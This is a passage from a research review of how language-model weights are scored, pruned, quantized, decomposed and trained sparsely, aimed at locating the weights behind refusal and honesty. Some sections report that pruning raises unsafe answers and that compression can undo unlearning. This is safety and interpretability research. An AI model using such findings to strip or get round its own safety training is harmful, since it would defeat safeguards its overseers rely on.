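| Method | Small weights at the start | Small weights during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense transfer | Pretrained values | Trained |
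| Dense transfer with freezing | Pretrained values | Frozen |
| Sparse transfer | Zero | Held at zero |
| Sparse-to-dense transfer | Zero | Free to grow back |

The two methods that kept the pretrained values did better than the two that began with zeros. On three easier tasks, the researchers could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights without any loss in performance, and on three harder ones they could freeze up to 70%. So performance depended much more on the values these weights already had than on adjusting them.

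Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong. They tested only whether fine-tuning on a particular task could repair it, and a task's training set is tiny compared with the text used in pretraining. More extensive retraining might well repair more of the damage.

They also report that quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, doesn't cause the same steady decline. The correlation between compression and performance loss was 0.975 to 1 for pruning, but only 0.32 to 0.87 for quantization. These correlations measure how steadily performance falls at one level of difficulty, not whether difficult tasks lose more than easy ones.

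### Super weights and benchmark scores

There is also good evidence that models can do without many of their small weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which magnitude pruning removed 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining. This is far more than Vicuna or OPT-175B could lose, so the limit depends on the model and the test. The results of better pruning methods also vary by model. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that perplexity stayed close to the original in most models after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, but Wanda raised it from 19.9 to 85.7 in Falcon 7B.

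Super weights are single weights whose removal ruins a whole model. Yu and others identified them in 2024 by tracing unusually large activations back to the weights that produce them. Most are in the output matrices of MLP layers. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights in OLMo-1B, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 and accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 61% to 27%, about the level of guessing. The same nine positions in this model produced the largest activations on all 1,000 texts the researchers tried, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular input.

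A handful of large weights can therefore matter more than millions of small ones. But size alone didn't reliably identify the weights that matter. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and measured no effect.

Their results for OLMo-7B also show that benchmark scores can hide damage. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet accuracy on the science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test ranks four fixed answers by the probability the model assigns to each, and this ranking can survive even when the model can no longer predict ordinary text. Milder pruning can also do hidden damage. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned models tend to repeat words and phrases endlessly, even after simple fine-tuning has recovered some of their knowledge. Fu and colleagues found that pruning also weakened the signals that separate true statements from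 false ones.

Weights that a model can't work without aren't necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the MLP output matrices, accuracy rose to 64%.

They conclude that important weights can't be trained in isolation, but smaller training steps might have worked. Their experiments all used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each step. When they trained the largest 4,096 weights along with their neighbours in the matrix, the loss rose from 2 to 202, which suggests that the steps were too big for such sensitive weights.

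### Safety after compression

A pruning method that scores weights on harmless text may delete weights that matter mostly for refusing harmful requests. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, tested this on six models that accept both images and text. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of each model's language component, and all six then gave more unsafe answers.

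One method for repairing a pruned model starts by finding the attention heads whose removal most changes the model's response to harmful requests. Within those heads, it restores deleted weights that scored high on refusals and narrowly missed the cut-off on harmless examples. For example, if pruning keeps the top 50% of weights ranked by their scores on harmless examples, a weight 55% of the way down that ranking would be restored if it were also in the top 10% on refusals. A weight 95% of the way down would normally stay deleted.

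| Model | Unsafe answers, intact | Unsafe answers, pruned | Unsafe answers, repaired | Weights restored per million deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 180 |

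Qwen2.5-VL had lost 3.5 billion weights. Restoring two per million of them, or only 7,000, reversed more than a quarter of the safety loss, which is striking if the result holds up.

The Mistral model's complete recovery is less impressive than it looks. Pruning added 28 unsafe answers out of 968, and the repair removed 29. The researchers also compared several cut-offs on the same test questions, and with another cut-off the model recovered only about half its loss. The other five models recovered between 15% and 37%.

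Li, Yi and colleagues didn't restore an equal number of random weights from the same heads, so it's unclear how much their choice of weights mattered. In two models, they also restored every weight in the chosen heads, which was 18 times as many as in the selective repair for one model and 650 times as many for the other. Each model then gave 47 unsafe answers out of 500, compared with 45 and 46 after the selective repair. They infer that some weights in these heads make a model less safe, but differences of one or two answers are too small to support that.

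The restored weights don't seem to be specific to safety either. When the researchers deleted 60% of Qwen2-VL's weights instead of half, its average score on two general tests fell to 48%. Restoring the supposed safety weights raised the score to 63%, but reduced unsafe answers only from 27.1% to 25.6%.

Wanda can also give a large weight a low score if its input is weak, so the deleted weights weren't necessarily small. The study is evidence that compression can remove weights that safety depends on, but not that those weights are unusually close to zero.

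### Small changes to existing weights

If preference training moves a pretrained weight from 0.8 to 0.803, almost all of its magnitude comes from pretraining, even if the model's refusals depend on the added 0.003. Setting the weight to zero also removes everything it did before preference training. Resetting it to 0.8 would test the later change alone.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

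Nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of changed weights, apart from the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The difference matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so a few simple patterns couldn't reproduce the changes.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting point, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the originals, at 41.9% versus 40.3% when trained with DPO and 72.2% versus 69.8% when trained with another method. Training only those weights was therefore enough, although the researchers could identify them only after training the full model once.

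They attribute the sparse changes mainly to training on text the model already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, compared with only about 7% for DPO on unfamiliar answers.

None of this shows whether the changed weights were small. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would therefore count as unchanged, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

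### What rounding hides

Many models store weights in a format called bfloat16, in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the numbers. If training adds 0.001 to two weights of different sizes, only one of the stored values changes:

| Weight before | Gap between neighbouring stored values | Stored weight after adding 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | About 0.004 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | About 0.00006 | About 0.011 |

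Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by checking whether each stored value had changed at all. They found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, so that more changes were large enough to alter the stored values, most of the sparsity disappeared.

The weights changed by reinforcement learning included more of the model's smallest weights than chance would predict, and fewer "principal weights". Principal weights are the largest entries in an approximation of a weight matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. Zhu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for high curvature, which takes too much compute to measure directly, and argue that reinforcement learning avoids changing the model along its most sensitive directions.

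Rounding could produce much of the same evidence. A smaller change is enough to alter a small weight's stored value after rounding, so small weights should be over-represented among the weights that changed. When the researchers removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights dropped further, which would also happen if rounding were the cause.

Zhu and colleagues' rotation experiment has the same difficulty, because rotating or reordering parts of two layers also alters which positions hold small weights. After this intervention, training no longer changed the same positions in those layers as it had in the original model. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained model's structure steers the changes. They argue that rounding can't be the whole cause, because the training software keeps its gradient calculations in a more precise format.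 Comparing the changes before rounding would help settle the question.

They also trained only selected weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on four sets of maths problems.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
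| Smallest weights | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Smallest or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random weights | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the smallest 59% of weights worked slightly better than training a random 74%. The difference is only about a point, so the experiment needs repeating, but small weights seem to be a reasonable place for a model to learn something new. The result doesn't show what those weights did before this training.

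Coarser rounding after training can also erase what a model has learned. Suppose a company compresses a model by rounding every weight to the nearest 0.1. A weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.42 to 0.44 becomes 0.4, as it would have without fine-tuning. A weight that moved from 0.44 to 0.46 becomes 0.5 instead of 0.4, so rounding makes that change five times larger. Any weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude becomes zero. Zhang and others reported in 2024 that such compression can bring back much of the knowledge that unlearning methods appeared to have removed from a model.

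### Dropping most of the changes

DARE, a method that Yu and others introduced in 2023, randomly deletes most of the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning, yet the model largely keeps its new abilities. This seems to suggest that small changes hardly matter.

However, DARE also enlarges the changes it keeps to compensate for those it deletes. Suppose 100 small changes each add 0.02 to an output, for a total of 2. Deleting 90 of them leaves 0.2, and multiplying the remaining ten by 10 restores the total to 2. The method works in this example because the changes all push the output in the same direction and any ten can replace the rest. So DARE is evidence that individual changes are replaceable, but not that the model could do without their combined effect.

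If many different subsets of the weight changes can restore a behaviour, finding one of them doesn't show that the behaviour depends on those weights in particular.

### Weak patterns and low curvature

Sharma and others (2023), cited by Yin and colleagues, found that deleting the patterns with small singular values from weight matrices in selected layers often improved a model's reasoning without retraining. This may be because these patterns add noise or compete with a better answer.

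The improvement depends on choosing the right layer and the right number of patterns to keep. When Yin and colleagues cut weak patterns from all of Vicuna-7B's linear layers at once, performance generally fell as they removed more. So at least some weak patterns are useful, even if a model sometimes does better without others.

Low curvature is also a poor guide to which weights can be removed safely, because researchers usually average curvature over many texts. Suppose one pattern in the weights has a curvature of 500 on one text in 1,000 and zero on the others. Its average is 0.5. A pattern with a curvature of 2 on every text averages 2 and ranks higher, although the first pattern matters far more for the one text it affects.

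In 2025, Merullo and others found that removing low-curvature patterns from language models greatly reduced their ability to recite memorised passages and largely spared logical reasoning, but also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. If researchers measured curvature only on ordinary text, weights used mainly to refuse harmful requests might look dispensable too.

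## Splitting weights into components and training models to be sparse

A single weight may take part in many behaviours, and a behaviour may depend on a pattern across thousands of weights in several layers. If so, no list of important weights will describe the behaviour well, however accurately the weights are scored. Parameter decomposition looks for such patterns in a trained model. Other methods change the training instead, either to leave so few weights that each has a clear function or to decide in advance where the model will store something.

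### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a model's weights as one long list, $\theta$, and look for components of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

SVD also writes a matrix as a sum, but it can't give more components than the smaller of the matrix's row and column counts, and a model in superposition may need more. One toy model has to reconstruct five inputs from two hidden numbers. The inputs are rarely active together, and for any one of them the model mostly needs a single column of the 2 × 5 weight matrix. The natural split is therefore into five components, one for each column, but SVD would give only two.

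Many sums satisfy the equation, including one in which the first component is the whole model. Braun and colleagues therefore train the components on three losses at once, a method they call attribution-based parameter decomposition:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \text{mean squared error}\Big(\theta,\ \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\Big(f(x;\theta),\ f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}P_c\big)\Big)$$

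$$L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}\ \sum_{m}\lambda_{c,m}^{\,p}$$

The first loss is small when the components add up to the original weights. For the second loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the input $x$, keeps the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and runs the model on their sum alone. $D$ measures how far this output is from the original model's.

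The third loss is lower for components made of few simple patterns. The $\lambda$ values are the singular values of a component's matrices, and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.5$, one pattern of strength 4 adds 2 to the loss, while two patterns of strength 2 together add about 2.83.

The method has practical drawbacks. Each component takes up as much memory as the model. Researchers also have to guess $k$, and gradient estimates can be wrong for large changes, as they can in SNIP.

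### Testing importance with random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each matrix into subcomponents of the simplest kind, one column times one row. There can be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns. For every subcomponent, a small extra network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the method checks the prediction by ablation. On each run it multiplies the subcomponent by

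$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.2 can end up anywhere between 0.2 and full strength. The whole objective is

$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 D\big(f(x;\theta),\,f(x;\theta_m)\big) + \beta_2 D_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3\sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights after this random weakening, and $D_{\text{layerwise}}$ is the same comparison with only one layer weakened at a time. The comparisons push up the importance of anything the model needs, and the last term pushes every importance down.

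Random strengths reveal a case that simple deletion misses. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to an output. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so they look unnecessary. At strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, however, they add 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 to the output, so the method has to count them as important.

The method can still miss back-ups. In the earlier example, a model refuses if two weights together contribute more than 1, and each contributes 2. If these weights were subcomponents, their importances would only have to add up to more than 0.5, so the method could give all of that importance to one and none to the other.

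### Results on toy models

Both methods recovered the directions of the five columns in the first toy model almost exactly. The components from Braun and colleagues were about 10% too short, while those from Bushnaq and colleagues had nearly the right length. When the model had an extra matrix in the middle that passed the hidden numbers on unchanged, the method from Braun and colleagues failed, but the one from Bushnaq and colleagues succeeded.

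A harder toy model computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The stochastic method found 100 subcomponents in the matrix that leads into the neurons, one for each function. It also worked when the neurons were divided between two or three layers. A search for important neurons or layers couldn't have separated these functions, so this is good evidence that a pattern across weights can be a better unit of analysis.

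The correct answer was less certain for the matrix that leads out of the neurons. The older method divided it into about 100 pieces, one per function, while the newer one found a single block that the model uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which to expect, but they now think the 100 pieces came from a bad choice of $k$. When they set the penalty on importance too high, their own method also produced about 100 pieces, but it reproduced the model's output less well. In a real language model, researchers would have only indirect evidence like this for choosing between decompositions.

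### Decomposing language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers, including one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose nearly a whole language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, and they decomposed everything except the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. Besides weakening random combinations of subcomponents, their version of the method also searches for the combination that does the most damage when weakened.

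The decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needs 205 on average at each token. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix in this model takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to describe, but it generally contributes to all 2.4 million weights in the matrix.

With all the subcomponents in place, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those with an importance above zero for each token, it rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore still do something. A longer search for harmful combinations made this clearer:

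| Steps in the search | Difference from the original model's predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a correct decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, but they don't consider this one robust beyond about 20 steps. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. As a proof of concept, the researchers used the decomposition to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

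Decomposing a whole network takes a lot of compute, and anyone studying one behaviour doesn't need most of the result. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs and leave all other inputs to one large component. They extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, from a four-layer transformer.

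### Editing components in larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, and a single matrix from each of the larger Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The method learns weight components together with features of the residual stream, and each feature switches one component on or off. The active components are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the rest of the model. In each matrix, an average of 32 of up to 36,864 components are active at each token.

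To test whether the components are useful for editing, Cao and colleagues trained a separate tool that splits the matrix's output into features. They picked a feature, estimated which components affected it most, subtracted those components from the weights and ran the model on a million tokens. Localisation is the share of the resulting change that fell on the chosen feature:

$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\text{change in chosen feature}}{\text{change in chosen feature} + \text{change in all others}}$$

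They then divided this by the localisation from removing the same number of randomly chosen components. If an edit changes the chosen feature by 2 and all the others by a total of 38, its localisation is 0.05. If removing random components gives a localisation of 0.01, the ratio is 5.

The table shows localisation for one matrix in each model, with the ratio in brackets. The transcoder is a replacement layer like those used to build attribution graphs. Cao and colleagues reinterpret it as a way of decomposing weights.

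| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.040 (3.1) | 0.013 (2.7) | 0.053 (6.7) |
| Transcoder | 0.049 (3.0) | 0.012 (4.3) | 0.050 (2.5) |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.017 (0.9) | 0.004 (0.5) | 0.020 (0.9) |

When they edited several features at once in Qwen, the new method's ratio reached 11.1.

The ratios overstate how precise the edits are. A localisation of 0.053 means that about 95% of the total change was in features the researchers didn't choose, although it was spread over tens of thousands of them. In Qwen, the new method and the transcoder have nearly the same localisation. The new method's ratio is higher almost entirely because its random baseline components cause changes that are less localised.

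This is also hard to call a decomposition of the weights because Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the components add up to the original matrix. The requirement had mixed effects on the older method and generally made the transcoder worse. Without it, subtracting a component may remove a pattern that the matrix never contained. The evidence that the components are the model's own parts is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can be useful for editing. In GPT-2 small, removing a pair of them suppressed an attention pattern that the model uses in indirect object identification.

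It is also unclear whether adversarial decomposition can work in large models, because its poor scores came from versions that Cao and colleagues trained themselves, on single matrices.

### Training with most weights at zero

If each weight in a dense model contributes to too many behaviours, one solution is to train a model with far fewer nonzero weights. Leo Gao and others did this at OpenAI in 2025, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so each neuron ended up with only a few connections. Unlike a dense model that is pruned after training, this model learns under the restriction from the beginning.

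They then searched for circuits behind simple programming tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. However, at a fixed size, a model with more zero weights predicts text less well. Larger models improved the balance between prediction and interpretability, but keeping the circuits easy to understand remained hard beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

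Even when a circuit is small, a person may not be able to say what each weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether this was possible for weights in MLP layers. They zeroed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

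They checked each rule by deleting the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then doing the reverse. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the intact model and 2.010 with the weight deleted. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, those positions recover 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.008, they recover 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. The strictest version of the test repeated the scoring on ten new samples of text.

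| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which is higher than the strictest test supports. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's share is about six times the dense model's. Part of that gap may arise because deleting one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which leaves the rule-writer with little to describe. Pass rates also differed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though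 the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights need no explanation, so most weights in a sparse model are interpretable. That is true, but a behaviour has to depend on the nonzero weights.

The rules also seem badly suited to refusal. They are short tests of nearby words, and they describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes. One weight involved in closing quotation marks scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. A weight that responds to harmful intent might need a rule about the meaning of a whole request, which tests of this kind can't express.

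### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, chooses the location before the model learns the behaviour. It multiplies each weight's usual training update by a mask that depends on the example:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if example $x$ may change weight $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the gradient is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the weight changes by −0.004 when the mask is 1 and doesn't change when the mask is 0.

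In one experiment, Cloud and others trained a small model on children's stories and used those about forests to update only a chosen part of it. Deleting that part then damaged the model's predictions of forest stories in particular. The method also worked when they labelled only some of the relevant examples. This is probably because, once the chosen part can predict forest stories, unlabelled ones produce smaller gradients and so change the rest of the model less.

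The mask limits which weights each example can change, but the whole model still processes every example. Other weights may learn something similar from unlabelled text, so researchers have to delete the chosen part and test what the model can still do.

Shilov and others developed a variant in 2025 and used it to confine knowledge of biology to chosen weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed those weights, the model needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to regain the knowledge as it did after a conventional unlearning method. That is encouraging, because a small number of examples could restore harmful answers in the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned.

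Gradient routing can't show where an existing chatbot stores anything. But researchers could use it to train a model to store refusals in weights they chose, then test whether SNIP, Wanda or a decomposition finds those weights.

### Refusal and honesty

None of these studies has located the weights responsible for refusal or honesty in a full-size chat model. The most complete decompositions are of small models with no chat training. Cao and colleagues worked on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, but they decomposed only one of its roughly 250 matrices and tested edits to general features of its activations. The sparse models write code or simple stories, and the gradient routing experiments dealt with subjects like forests and biology.

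Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method looks like the most practical starting point for locating the weights responsible for refusal, because it doesn't require decomposing the whole model. But the components it finds will include general-purpose ones, so researchers would still need comparison data before deleting any of them.
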